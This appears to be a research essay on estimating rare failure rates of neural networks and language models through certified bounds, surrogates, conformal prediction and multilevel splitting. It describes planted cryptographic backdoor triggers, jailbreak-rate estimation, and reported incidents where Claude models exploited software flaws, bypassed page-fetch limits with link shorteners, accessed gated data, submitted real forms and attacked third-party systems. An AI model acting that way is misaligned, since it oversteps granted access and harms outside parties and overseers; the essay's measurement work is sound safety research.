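A five-step argument also gives a general reason to doubt that a useful certified bound exists for an arbitrary network. Suppose the inputs include 20 random bits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and that a network is safe on all inputs.

1. Another network can match the safe one except on a secret trigger. One extra neuron is enough. It counts how many of the 20 bits match a secret pattern, subtracts 19 and applies ReLU. The result is 1 for the secret pattern and 0 for every other. A large weight on this neuron makes the network fail on the trigger, which has a probability of 2⁻²⁰, or about 10⁻⁶.
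2. Someone who only runs the two networks can't tell them apart without hitting the trigger. In 100,000 random runs, the chance of hitting it is about 9%.
3. If no run hits the trigger, any procedure that relies only on the runs produces the same surrogate S and error bound E for both networks.
4. A certified bound must be valid for both. On the trigger, the altered network scores above the final level L, so S + E must be above L there.
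5. Any pattern that hasn't come up could be the trigger. After 100,000 runs, more than 90% of the 1,048,576 patterns remain, so S + E must exceed L on more than 90% of inputs.

The certified upper limit on p* is therefore above 0.9, although the true value is either zero or one in a million. The rule of three gives a 95% confidence limit of 3 × 10⁻⁵ from the same 100,000 clean runs. The certified limit is much higher because it must hold for every possible position of the trigger, while the statistical limit may fail for up to 5% of random samples.

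The third step fails for a surrogate made from the weights. A copy with rounded weights would probably keep the extra neuron and fail on the same trigger, so E could be small for both networks. But a much smaller copy might lose it, since a neuron that is zero on all but one input in a million seems an obvious choice for removal.

The second step fails if the tester can inspect the weights. In this example, the extra neuron is easy to see, and bound propagation would find it. The argument therefore rules out certified bounds based only on runs and some general knowledge of networks. Whether access to the weights makes a certified bound possible depends on how hard they are to analyse.

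### How hard it is to read the weights

Wang and Tsiotras cite a proof that exact verification is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most researchers doubt. One of the competition's tasks shows why by turning a logical formula into a ReLU network with one hidden layer, whose inputs stand for the formula's variables. Some input gives a specified output if and only if some choice of true and false values satisfies the formula. A fast, exact verifier for all networks would therefore solve satisfiability, which is NP-complete. Calculating p* exactly is at least as hard as counting the satisfying choices.

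NP-hardness shows only that some networks are hard to certify, but cryptography gives a way to build such networks on purpose. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) use digital signatures to build triggers, so that finding one by running the network would require forging a signature. For some simple training methods, they also hide a trigger so that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no fast algorithm can distinguish the altered network from an ordinary one, even by reading every weight.

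This limits certification of the ordinary networks too. Suppose a fast verifier never gave a false proof and could often prove that an ordinary network of this kind has no failures in some region. It couldn't prove the same of an altered network with a trigger there, so its output would help distinguish the two, which the result rules out. A fast verifier that gives no false proofs must therefore almost always fail on the ordinary networks as well. Running the network still shows whether any single input causes a failure, but the coverage condition of Cérou and colleagues requires a guarantee for a whole region, which such a verifier can almost never provide.

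A cryptographic trigger may matter little for p*. If it depends on 256 secret random bits, ordinary traffic will never contain it, and an estimate of p* that ignores it is still correct for all practical purposes. However, an attacker who knows the secret can use the trigger at will. A bound that holds at every input has to allow for such triggers, however improbable they are under π, which is one reason to consider error bounds that hold only with high probability.

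The usual reply is that trained networks need not be worst cases. Verifiers do much better in practice than the theory guarantees. In 2025, three verifiers solved all 100 of the competition's logical formulas, which had up to 100 variables. Developers can also train networks to be easy to verify, as Newhouse and colleagues did by limiting the weights. A network with random weights is extremely unlikely to contain a working trigger, so an estimate can ignore triggers and still be accurate on average over such networks.

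The reply is reasonable, but it replaces a proof with an assumption about training. Training selects weights for a purpose, so they aren't random, and a developer or someone who tampers with the training data may have planted a trigger in the network. To get a certified bound this way, one would have to state precisely what training can't produce and prove E from that. Wu and colleagues list both trained networks and deliberately chosen ones as open problems.

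## Statistical and approximate error bounds, and where they run out

Without a proof, an error bound has to rest on an assumption about the true score, as Gaussian process bounds mainly do, or on test runs, as conformal prediction bounds do. Both methods can supply an error bound E(x) for a neural network, but neither guarantees that the bound is valid at every input.

### Gaussian process error bars

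A Gaussian process treats the true score as a random function. The user chooses a prior, which gives the score at each input a normal distribution and specifies how strongly the scores at any two inputs correlate. The correlation usually falls as the inputs get farther apart. Conditioning on the runs made so far gives each input a new mean and standard deviation. The mean serves as the surrogate S, and a multiple of the standard deviation as E.

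Suppose the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the only run so far had a score of 2. At an input whose score has correlation 0.9 with that run's, the mean becomes 1.8 and the standard deviation 0.44. At a distant input with correlation 0.1, they become 0.2 and 0.995, so we have learned almost nothing about the score there.

If the prior is right, the true score at an input lies within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean with probability 95%, and within 5.33 with probability 1 − 10⁻⁷. Widening the band requires no further runs, but the extra confidence comes entirely from assuming that the errors are normal. If they instead followed a Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom and the same standard deviation, about one in 600 would exceed 5.33 standard deviations, rather than one in ten million.

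For a given prior, the standard deviation depends on which inputs the system has run on, but not on their scores. If the run above had scored 20 instead of 2, the standard deviation nearby would still be 0.44. In practice, users re-estimate the prior from the runs, so a surprising score widens the error bars everywhere, but only after a run has produced one.

### Joining a Gaussian process to splitting

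*Bayesian subset simulation* (Bect, Li and Vazquez, 2016) uses a Gaussian process to guide multilevel splitting. The algorithm weights each particle by the Gaussian process's probability that the particle's true score exceeds the level, instead of keeping or discarding it. A particle whose predicted mean score is one standard deviation below the level gets a weight of 0.16.

At each stage, the algorithm chooses the next level so that the weights fall to a tenth of their previous values on average. It also runs the true system on a few inputs, choosing each one to minimise the expected probability of placing an input on the wrong side of the level. Once that probability is less than half the estimated probability of exceeding the level, the algorithm resamples the particles by weight, moves them and starts the next stage. The last stage has a much stricter tolerance and uses a large share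 of the true-system runs.

One test function had two inputs and a failure probability of 5.6 × 10⁻⁹. With 8,000 particles, the method needed about 63 true runs on average to reach a relative error of about 10%. If each run took a second, the whole calculation would take about three minutes, compared with 19 hours for subset simulation on the true score. Bect and colleagues also found large savings on a bending beam with two inputs and an oscillator with six. They attribute the rapid fall in the error to the smoothness of these functions, which the Gaussian process uses.

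The final estimate is the failure probability averaged over the Gaussian process posterior. The method does not correct this estimate with a separate sample of true runs, so if the prior is wrong, the estimate can be wrong however many particles are used. Bect and colleagues recommend several passes with stricter tolerances, if the budget allows, to make sure no failure mode has been missed. These passes can find regions where the posterior variance is high, but they are unlikely to find regions where the variance is low and the prediction is wrong.

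### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction needs no prior. *Uncertainty Quantification of Surrogate Models using Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes the common version, which splits the true runs into a training set for the surrogate and a calibration set for measuring its errors. For a chosen miss rate α, the steps are as follows.

1. Compute the error |S − S*| on each of the n calibration runs and sort the errors from smallest to largest.
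2. Take the error at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and call it q.
3. For a new input x, predict that the true score lies between S(x) − q and S(x) + q.

With 99 runs and α = 0.01, q is the largest of the 99 errors. The guarantee assumes that the calibration inputs and the new input are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from π are exchangeable. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so it is the largest with probability 1%. The band's coverage, the probability that it contains the true score, is therefore at least 99% for any surrogate and any distribution of the errors.

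This band has the same width everywhere. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) points out that this amounts to calibrating a trivial uncertainty model, which assumes the surrogate has no error. One can start from a better model, for example by dividing each error by a Gaussian process's standard deviation before sorting. Jaber, Blot and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Approach To Gaussian Process Surrogate Evaluation With Coverage Guarantees*, combine conformal prediction with Gaussian processes so that the coverage of the error bars no longer depends on the prior alone.

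However, the guarantee holds only on average over inputs. *Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference* (2020) distinguishes this marginal coverage from conditional coverage, which would hold separately at each input. A 99% band can have the promised coverage and still be wrong at every input in a region of probability 10⁻⁴, and that region may contain all the failures.

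### The coverage floor

As with any error bound that fails on some inputs, a band that misses a fraction α of them raises the upper limit on p* by α:

p* ≤ π(S + E > L) + α.

The upper limit can never be less than α, so a 99% band can't show that the failure probability is below 1%, even if the surrogate is perfect.

Lowering this floor requires more calibration runs. The position (n + 1)(1 − α) can't exceed n, so α must be at least 1/(n + 1). Reaching α = 10⁻⁶ therefore takes 999,999 runs of the true system, with q equal to the largest error among them. Even then, 10⁻⁶ is only the average miss rate over all possible calibration sets. For a particular set, the actual rate exceeds 10⁻⁶ with probability 37%. Reducing that probability to 5% takes about three million runs, as in the rule of three. The general inequality that Bousquet reviews is looser because it covers all possible shifts of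 the surrogate at once, and it could require about 130 million runs.

The calibration runs are a plain sample from π, so if three million of them contain no failure, the rule of three bounds p* by 10⁻⁶ without a surrogate. The bound from the conformal band adds π(S + E > L) to the same 10⁻⁶, so it cannot be tighter. Conformal bands can still help bound failure rates of several per cent, where a few hundred calibration runs are enough.

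A Gaussian process avoids this floor only because its prior specifies how rare large errors are. Checking that assumption at the 10⁻⁶ level would take millions of calibration runs.

### Recalibrating at each level

One could instead calibrate only where failures are expected. Suppose inputs with S > l have probability 10⁻⁴. One could draw 99 inputs from this region by splitting on the surrogate, run the true system on them, and construct a 99% band for the region alone. The band's misses would add only 10⁻⁴ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁶ to the limit on p*, so 99 runs appear to achieve what would otherwise take a million.

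But this limit covers only failures with S > l. Any failures with lower surrogate scores belong to the missed mass, and runs from above l can't reveal them. Showing with 95% confidence that their probability is below 10⁻⁶ would take about three million failure-free runs from below l, so the earlier floor still applies. Repeating the calibration at every level doesn't help, because nearly all of the probability lies at the lowest scores.

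Samples from the region where the surrogate is high show its false alarms but not the failures it scores too low. In the earlier example, 10,000 calibration runs from the region that contains the timeouts but no wrong answers would give a narrow band, even though 90% of the failure probability lies outside that region.

The right sample for this purpose would be random true failures. If 100 independent draws from π conditioned on failure all had S > l, we could conclude with 95% confidence, by the rule of three, that at most 3% of p* lies below the level. This guarantee would be relative to p*, so it would hold however small p* is. But drawing random failures is the original problem. Splitting on the true score can supply approximate draws, but it requires the many true runs that the surrogate was meant to avoid, and it can also lose a failure region.

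### When a rough error estimate was enough

A bound too weak to certify p* may still guide the sampling. Cérou and colleagues had no valid bound for the heated plate's peak temperature, so they used their bound on the error in the temperature gradient as E.

The estimates were still accurate over 100 runs with 200 snapshots each, which Cérou and colleagues call surprising. One likely reason is that the gradient bound still follows the trend of the true error. The bound is zero at inputs whose full solution the surrogate has stored, and large where no combination of the stored solutions fits well. The problem was also fairly easy, with only four input variables.

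A later paper by the same three researchers, *Adaptive Reduced Tempering for Bayesian Inverse Problems and Rare Event Simulation* (Cérou, Héas and Rousset, 2024), presents a method that needs only such a rough estimate. It replaces the hard cutoff S > l with smooth weights. Let D(x) be the surrogate's shortfall, which is zero if the predicted output reaches the failing value and otherwise the fraction by which it falls short. The proposal density is π(x)e^(−βD(x)), rescaled to integrate to 1.

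At β = 0, the proposal is π itself. As β rises, inputs that the surrogate places far from failure become rarer. At β = 50, an input that falls 2% short has a weight of 0.37, and one 10% short has 0.007. The algorithm raises β in small steps, reweighting and moving a population of particles, just as splitting raises the level. It stops at a critical β, takes a snapshot, rebuilds the surrogate and repeats.

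To find the critical β, the algorithm compares the proposal with a pessimistic version that uses D + E in place of D, and stops when the relative entropy between the two exceeds a threshold. If E is the same at every input, it cancels when the weights are rescaled, and the relative entropy is zero however large E is. The test therefore depends only on how E varies between inputs, so a conformal band of constant width would be useless here. Cérou and colleagues rule out a constant nonzero E by requiring E to be zero at the snapshots.

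If Z is the average of e^(−βD) under π, each failing snapshot x contributes Z × e^(βD(x)) to the estimate of p*, and every other snapshot contributes zero. The experiments estimate a different quantity that also partly counts near misses. At their final β of 50, this quantity would be about 1.8 times p* in the earlier normal example with L = 4.75, so counting only true failures is safer.

### How much computation it saves

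Cérou and colleagues describe the saving as close to a factor of ten. For the heated plate, they also measured processor time, comparing the method at equal accuracy with tempering on the true score:

| Patches | Speed of surrogate relative to true model | Speed of surrogate with error estimate | Overall saving in processor time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 63 times | 29 times | 17 times |
| 25 | 12 times | 3 times | none |

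With 25 patches, the error estimate was the main obstacle. The work of computing and updating it grows with the square of the number of patches, and rebuilding the surrogate took 68% of the processor time. Cérou and colleagues attribute this to the reduced basis surrogate, not to tempering, and suggest ways to update it with less computation.

The result also casts doubt on the tenfold saving that the earlier splitting method achieved with 25 patches. That figure included true runs and surrogate evaluations but not the time spent rebuilding the surrogate. The saving could be much smaller in processor time, but the table doesn't show that it would vanish, because the two experiments differ in several settings.

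With four patches, the two methods performed similarly. Tempering did slightly better for the average temperature and slightly worse on the one-dimensional spline problem. It is simpler to program because it needs no nested regions or coverage test.

### What smooth weights can still miss

The weight e^(−βD(x)) is positive at every input, so the proposal can produce any failure, however badly the surrogate underrates it. Domination therefore holds, and the missed mass is zero. With exact sampling and an exact Z, the estimate is unbiased whatever the surrogate's errors. This is an advantage over a hard cutoff, which permanently excludes every failure below the level.

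The price is a variance that can be enormous. For a single snapshot,

relative variance = (Z/p*) × (average of e^(βD) over all true failures) − 1.

Suppose the surrogate again recognises timeouts but scores wrong answers like ordinary inputs, whose scores fall halfway short of failure. At β = 50, a wrong answer has a weight of e^(−25), or 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹. If Z is 2 × 10⁻⁷, the proposal produces a wrong answer about once in 16 billion draws, compared with about once in 1.1 million for plain sampling from π. A few hundred snapshots will give an estimate near 10⁻⁷, a tenth of the true value, and repeated runs will agree. The estimate is unbiased only because a wrong answer would add about 14,000 to the sum.

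The estimator is unbiased but unreliable, as in the apparent bias of ordinary splitting, though here the surrogate's mistake is the cause. A smaller β would make wrong answers more common in the proposal, but it would also produce more harmless draws. Mixing in some draws from π would also limit the weights.

The error estimate gives little protection at the critical β, even if it is large for wrong answers. The pessimistic version uses D + E, so it gives uncertain inputs even less weight than the proposal does. Cérou and colleagues mention the opposite choice, which would favour uncertain inputs, but say it seems to make the calculations less robust. As in the splitting method, the method takes early snapshots at the particle with the largest E, which can reveal a neglected region only if a particle is already there. The method also drops the coverage test, the only step intended to check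 whether the proposal misses failures.

### Why success on smooth problems is weak evidence for networks

Approximate bounds have worked on problems with a lot of helpful structure. The plate's temperature changes gradually as each patch's conductivity changes, so a full solution for one plate is a good guide to the temperatures of similar plates. Its failures also share a physical cause, poor conduction, which the surrogate can learn from moderately hot plates before training on any that fail.

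A network may fail without such warning. For the 20-bit hidden trigger from the previous section, suppose the true system has run on all 20 patterns that differ from the trigger in a single bit, and all of them scored low. A Gaussian process that assumes similar inputs have similar scores would predict a low score for the trigger too, with a narrow error bar because there are so many runs nearby. This is an extreme case, but Angell and colleagues found that language models are sensitive to innocent rewordings, which suggests that ordinary models are not smooth either.

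The rough error estimate for the plate is also better than anything readily available for a network. Because it comes from the residual of the heat equation, it responds to a poor approximation even at an input unlike the earlier snapshots. For a network, one would usually have to learn the error estimate from runs, perhaps by training a second network to predict where the surrogate goes wrong. If none of those runs contains a wrong answer, the surrogate and its error estimate are likely to miss the same wrong answers.

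A more relevant test would use a network with a planted failure of known probability, such as the 20-bit trigger, and leave that failure out of the surrogate's training data. The experiments on Bayesian subset simulation and adaptive reduced tempering include no such test.

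## Whether a learned system has a score with usable levels

Splitting also needs a score that rises on the way to failure, which an error bound cannot provide. For the heated plate, temperature is an obvious choice because it passes through many harmless values before it reaches the failing one. For a neural network, someone has to choose the score, and some failures have very few candidates.

### What splitting needs from a score

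A useful score rises gradually. If only one in 10,000 of the inputs above a level exceeds the next value the score can take, a population of 1,000 will contain no such input about 90% of the time, in which case the run ends. The score also has to separate nearby inputs, since the algorithm can't choose between inputs that tie. And it should rank inputs roughly by their chance of leading to a failure, because the algorithm copies the highest-scoring inputs and searches around them.

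The ranking matters even when safe inputs never tie and the levels can rise as slowly as one likes. A contrived score with both properties assigns each safe input a fixed random number between 0 and 1, and each failure a 2. A high score then doesn't indicate that a safe input is close to failure. At a level that one input in 1,000 exceeds, the Markov chain rejects about 999 of every 1,000 moves, and the search for failures is no faster than plain sampling.

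*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents a splitting method for classifiers and language models. The method requires the share of failures among inputs above a level to grow as the level rises. The random score meets this condition, and so does any score for which failure means exceeding the final level, because failures stay above every level while safe inputs fall below as the level rises. The condition is therefore too weak to identify a good score.

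### The ideal score

For a process that unfolds in time, the ideal score is the probability of eventual failure given the present state, which mathematicians call the committor. Bréhier and Lelièvre (2018), in *On a New Class of Score Functions to Estimate Tail Probabilities*, show that for a large number N of paths, the relative variance is ln(1/p*)/N with the ideal score, as in the idealised theorems. It can reach 2(1 − p*)/(p*N) with the worst possible score, which is twice the relative variance of plain sampling with N runs. For p* = 10⁻⁶ and N = 1,000, the relative errors are 12% with the ideal score and about 4,500% with the worst.

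The ideal score is unavailable because its value at the start of the process is p* itself, and splitting would also need its value at every later state. Formulas for it exist only for simple random processes. A rough substitute can be used instead, since the estimate stays unbiased for any score, provided that every failing path exceeds the top level, but a poor score increases the variance.

Sometimes even the ideal score, the probability of eventual failure, has no usable levels. Suppose a failure requires three unlikely steps in a row, each with probability 1 in 100. The ideal score rises from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴, to 10⁻² and then to 1, and splitting can use each of these values as a level. If a single step with probability 10⁻⁶ causes the failure instead, the ideal score never exceeds 10⁻⁶ until the failure happens, so no choice of score will make splitting better than plain sampling.

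An image classifier has no future in this sense, since the image already determines whether the classifier fails. For a classifier, the relevant quantity is the chance that a few more moves of the Markov chain would reach a failure. The idealised theorems don't show this because they assume fresh independent draws above each level, and under that assumption every continuous score performs equally well.

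A plausible score can still give bad estimates. Bréhier and Lelièvre simulated a randomly fluctuating quantity that keeps drifting back to zero, and a path failed if it was above a threshold at the final time. The obvious score is the highest value the path has reached so far, but most paths that cross the threshold do so early and then fall back. In one test with this score, where the failure probability was 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ and each run used 100 paths, 51% of the runs estimated the probability as zero because none of their final paths failed.

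The replacement for this score has two stages. Before a path crosses the threshold, the score is the remaining distance to it. After the path crosses, the score is the latest time at which it is still above the threshold. With this score, no run returned zero, but the variance fell by only about a third and was still 13 times that of the ideal score.

### Image classifiers under random noise

Classifiers of noisy images come closest to meeting all the requirements. A classifier computes a number called a logit for each class and picks the class with the highest logit. In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) took one image at a time, added random noise within a fixed range to every pixel, and estimated how often the classifier's answer changed. Their score was the logit margin, which is the highest logit among the other classes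 minus the logit of the original class. The classifier fails when this margin reaches zero.

The margin varies continuously with the pixels, so ties almost never occur and a small change in the noise changes the score only slightly. The margin also determines the classifier's answer, and an image whose top two classes score close together usually needs less further change to be classified differently than one whose top two are far apart.

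The first test of the method used a small six-input network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. Earlier researchers had specified 500 properties for it, and exact verification had shown that 172 of them each have at least one input that violates them. Splitting with 10,000 particles found a violation for each of the 172. Plain sampling missed eight, even with ten billion samples. A typical splitting run took about three seconds, and a typical plain sampling run took about three minutes.

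For the other 328 properties, the failure probability is zero and ordinary splitting would never finish, because the levels would keep approaching zero without reaching it. Webb and colleagues therefore stop once the running estimate falls below a chosen minimum and return zero, which the method did for all 328. In a later experiment they set the minimum at e⁻²⁵⁰, about 10⁻¹⁰⁹. Returning zero doesn't prove that the failure probability is zero, however small the minimum, because the chains may have missed a failure region.

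Larger inputs needed longer chains. For handwritten digits, 250 steps per level gave acceptable accuracy and 1,000 gave high accuracy, while colour images with about four times as many inputs needed more steps. The largest network had about two million parameters. With 300 particles, the splitting estimates agreed with plain sampling and took five to fifteen minutes each instead of an hour. But those checks used five million plain samples, which are too few to test estimates much below 10⁻⁶. They also covered only noise around particular images, a much narrower distribution than the images a deployed classifier would receive.

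Later work tried to replace the margin with a learned score. Wang and colleagues train a second network to place a classifier's failures and correct cases in different regions of an abstract space, then score each new image by where it falls relative to the known cases. On 100 images of handwritten digits with noise, their average error was 400 to 500 times smaller than that of an older form of subset simulation. They attribute the older method's errors to a badly set threshold, which caused false alarms on 70 of the images. The comparison is therefore not evidence against the margin. The average failure rate was about 0.4%, which plain sampling can estimate easily.

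A learned score of this kind needs examples of failures beforehand. If those examples omit a kind of failure, the score may rank failures of that kind with the harmless inputs.

### Single tokens from small transformers

Text doesn't vary continuously. Replacing one token in a prompt can change the output completely, and there may be no prompt in between. Parulekar and Liu therefore run splitting on activations, the numbers a model computes internally. They use the 512 activations that a small transformer produces just before its final step, which computes a logit for every token in the vocabulary.

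The task, taken from Wu and Hilton, is to estimate how often a given target token has the highest logit when the prompt consists of random tokens. The new method, gradient activation adaptive multilevel splitting (GA-AMLS), has four stages.

1. Run the model on 65,536 random prompts and record the activation for each.
2. Transform the activations so that all 512 coordinates have mean 0 and variance 1 and are uncorrelated.
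3. Approximate their distribution by 512 independent Student-t distributions with five degrees of freedom, which have heavier tails than normal distributions.
4. Run adaptive splitting on 2,000 activations. The score is the target token's logit minus the highest other logit, and the final level is zero.

At each level, every particle attempts 900 moves. Each move combines a random step with a small drift towards activations that are more probable under the fitted distribution. The algorithm rejects any move that would take the particle below the level, and applies a further acceptance rule that preserves the fitted distribution. The gradient in the method's name supplies the drift, so it keeps the particles among plausible activations and doesn't point towards the target token. The rising levels bring the particles closer to the target.

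Parulekar and Liu's GA-AMLS avoids the difficulty of finding a good score, since the margin is exact and continuous. It approximates the input distribution instead, whereas Cérou and colleagues sample from the true distribution and approximate the score. Even with unlimited particles and perfect chains, GA-AMLS would give the failure probability under the fitted distribution, with no bound on its distance from p*.

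The distance can be large because 65,536 recorded activations contain almost no information about events with probability 10⁻⁹, so any estimate of that probability depends mostly on the assumed shape of the tail. A coordinate exceeds 5.9 about once in 1,000 draws under a Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom, but only about twice in a billion under a standard normal distribution.

### How GA-AMLS performed

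Parulekar and Liu tested the method on transformers with one, two and four layers, using eight prompt distributions and 256 target tokens for each. The target probabilities ranged from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵. To compare estimators, they also designed a new measure of error, the shifted-power Bregman loss. For a true probability q and an estimate p, it is

loss = q^(α−2) × ∫ (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, with t running from q to p.

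The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero, and α sets the penalty for underestimates. Ignoring ε, an estimate 1,000 times too high and one 1,000 times too low each have a loss of about 59 at α = 1.5. At α = 2, the overestimate has a loss of 5.9 and the underestimate 992. An optional weight can make the rarest targets count for more.

The main competitor was quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), an activation-based estimator by Wu and Hilton that tends to overestimate. The average losses were as follows, with lower values better:

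| Layers | GA-AMLS, α = 1.5 | QLD, α = 1.5 | GA-AMLS, α = 2 | QLD, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.3 | 67.3 | 670 | 7.9 |
| 2 | 50.8 | 53.7 | about 20,500 | 2,017 |
| 4 | 27.6 | 47.0 | 4,547 | 857 |

The ranking reverses because GA-AMLS makes some severe underestimates, which dominate the average at α = 2. Someone auditing for catastrophic failures may prefer QLD for that reason. But QLD's advantage comes partly from a bias that one could add to any method. Multiplying every GA-AMLS estimate by 1,000 would raise the loss of an exact estimate from zero to 5.9 and reduce the loss of an estimate 1,000 times too low to zero.

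Neither method is accurate in absolute terms. The best average loss in the table, 17.3 at α = 1.5, is what an estimator would have if it were wrong by a factor of about 110 on every token. Large errors on a few tokens account for much of an average like this, so the typical error may be smaller.

Repeating a run doesn't expose these errors. In a study of 264 targets, some chosen because GA-AMLS had badly underestimated them, repeated estimates for the same token typically varied by about 25% or less. But the errors for different tokens varied by factors of 5 to more than 1,000, depending on the setting. The chains also appeared to mix well, since scores became nearly unrelated to their earlier values within tens of steps and each level allowed 900 steps.

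The evidence suggests that the underestimates come from the fitted distribution instead. On 12 targets from the hardest prompt distribution, Parulekar and Liu varied only how heavy the assumed tails were. With three degrees of freedom, none of the 12 estimates was too low by a factor of 1,000 or more. The number rose to one with the usual five degrees, six with ten, and 11 with normal distributions. Letting the coordinates take extreme values together, instead of treating them as independent, eliminated the one such underestimate at five degrees of freedom. Results on two easier prompt distributions were much less sensitive to tail heaviness.

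In practice, one would have to choose the tails without knowing the true probability. Parulekar and Liu tuned the method on tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³, where plain sampling is practical. This is sensible, but it assumes that tails that work at 10⁻⁴ will also work at 10⁻⁹.

The reference values are uncertain too. They come from 2³² random prompts, so a token with probability 10⁻⁹ appears only about four times, which gives a relative error of 48%. At 10⁻⁷ the error is below 5%. The benchmark selects tokens by these noisy values, so some of the rarest targets qualify only because they came up more often than expected, and accurate estimates of their probabilities will look too low.

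This noise doesn't explain all of GA-AMLS's advantage on rare targets. At α = 1.5, GA-AMLS beat QLD in all three models on tokens that appeared between 50 and 199 times, for which the reference error is at most 14%. But on tokens that appeared at least 2,000 times, with probabilities above about 5 × 10⁻⁷, QLD was better in the two- and four-layer models.

Parulekar and Liu describe the method as a diagnostic, not a way to certify safety. Some activations in its final population may not correspond to any possible text, because the sampler moves through a continuous space and there are only finitely many prompts of a given length. They haven't tested it on larger models, natural prompts or failures that take more than one token. It also takes 300 to 400 times as long as QLD for each target.

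### Whole answers graded by a judge

No single logit margin separates harmful answers from harmless ones, so researchers often ask a second language model, the judge, to grade the whole answer. If the judge gives a grade from 1 to 5 and failure means a 5, splitting has at most four conditional probabilities to estimate, however many particles it uses.

Four levels could be enough if they were well spaced. For p* = 10⁻⁶, each conditional probability would have to be about 3.2%. With 1,000 independent draws at each level, the relative error would be about 35%, compared with 12% for a continuous score.

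Grades are unlikely to be spaced so conveniently. Suppose one answer in 100 gets at least a 4, but only one in 10,000 of those gets a 5. The algorithm reaches grade 4 and then has 1,000 particles on a plateau. About 90% of the time, none of them is a failure, so they all tie at 4 and the run returns zero. The grades reduce the search by a factor of 100, but plain sampling has to cover the remaining factor of 10,000. Breaking the ties at random doesn't help, because the levels it creates are as useless as those of the random score.

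One could compute an expected grade from the judge's probabilities instead of using its final grade. If the judge assigns probability 0.98 to grade 1 and 0.02 to grade 2, the expected grade is 1.02, which ranks the answer above one with an expected grade of 1.0001. Nearly all the values lie close to 1, but splitting uses only their order. Wang and colleagues similarly obtain a continuous value from Llama-Guard-3-8B, a model that classifies answers as safe or unsafe. They take the probability it assigns to "unsafe" at the first token and count a failure when that probability exceeds 0.8.

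The order of the judge's scores may not mean anything among ordinary answers. Developers train a judge to tell safe answers from unsafe ones, but not usually to decide which of two harmless answers came closer to being harmful. Averaging ten grades would give 41 possible values, but many of the differences would be noise in the grading.

Applying splitting token by token also requires grading unfinished text. An answer may begin with apparently harmful instructions and end in a refusal. If the score is the worst grade so far, this resembles the test in which most paths crossed the threshold and then fell back. A two-stage score like that of Bréhier and Lelièvre might remedy this. Once the text had crossed the threshold for harm, its level would depend on how late in the answer it was still above that threshold. The score would still need useful values before the crossing.

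Wang and colleagues also applied their method to jailbreaks, using the judge's internal activations to build the score. An attacking model tried each request on Llama-3.1-8B up to 20 times. At a typical turn, between 5% and 25% of the attacks succeeded. To turn this into a rare event, they assumed that only a small fraction of users, for example one in 1,000, are attackers, and multiplied the success rate by that fraction. The average error was 2.6%, but the reference values were uncertain by about 28%.

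The calculation depends on a correction measured from labelled answers. Let T be the event that an answer is a true jailbreak and A the event that its score is high. Then

P(T) = P(A) × P(T given A) / P(A given T).

Measuring the last term requires a sample of true jailbreaks. There were plenty here because the attacks often worked, but for a failure that occurs once in a million attacks, collecting that sample runs into the original problem that failures are too rare to sample directly. The correction also transferred poorly to a different style of attack, where the error was about 42% and fell to 2.9% only after the correction was measured again.

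Their theoretical guarantee limits overestimates, which are less dangerous than underestimates. If no level's estimate is too high on average, the running estimate is at least 20 times the probability it targets in at most 5% of runs. The guarantee does not limit how far the estimate can fall below that probability.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) also studies rare events in whole answers. According to Parulekar and Liu, the paper uses a Markov chain to sample complete answers from a distribution tilted towards the event. Like adaptive reduced tempering, this method replaces hard levels with gradual weights, but it still needs a quantity that increases as answers get closer to the event, and it has to generate whole answers repeatedly.

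### Agents that act over many steps

An agent is a language model that takes actions, such as opening web pages or running commands, and chooses each one after seeing the result of the last. An agent runs in steps, so splitting could copy promising runs partway through and continue each copy with new random choices. This would avoid the fitted distribution of GA-AMLS, but it requires a partial score and a way to resume a run from the middle.

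Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes failures that make a hard test case. Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data behind a token or fee, and used link shorteners to get around limits in a page-fetching tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) adds that in one case Claude Haiku 4.5 told a local police department that it might have information about a homicide.

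A score for the police tip is easy to invent in hindsight, but its levels may not be usable. It could give one point for opening the site, two for reaching the form, three for filling it in and four for submitting it. Opening the site may be a normal part of the task, though, and a single action may take the agent from reading the form to submitting it, so the probability of failure could stay low until the last step. This score would also miss the other kinds of failure.

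The workarounds look more promising, because an agent has to meet a restriction before it can get around one. A score could count blocked requests and then repeated attempts to reach the same data. This would create a level for runs that keep trying after being blocked, which an ordinary run may seldom reach. One would have to measure whether enough of those runs go on to get around the restriction.

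A score could also be based on an agent's written reasoning. SecurityWeek describes one of four earlier incidents in which Claude models attacked real systems during cybersecurity tests. In that incident, 87% of the model's reasoning treated the systems as part of the authorised exercise, and only 1% raised the possibility that they belonged to an unrelated third party. A score based on expressed doubts would have barely changed during the failure.

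Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for such incidents in about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, for signs of internet access. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. If the first pass were used as a simple level, it would leave one incident per 2.3 million flagged transcripts.

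An earlier scan found three incidents in about 141,000 transcripts, or one in 47,000. The transcripts came from cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have had internet access. Knowing the type of test and its network settings thus narrowed the search far more than looking for web addresses. All four incidents came from tests by one outside partner, in which a configuration error had connected the model to the open internet. These ratios aren't estimates of a deployment failure rate, but judging by them, a good score may have to include the agent's circumstances as well as its behaviour.

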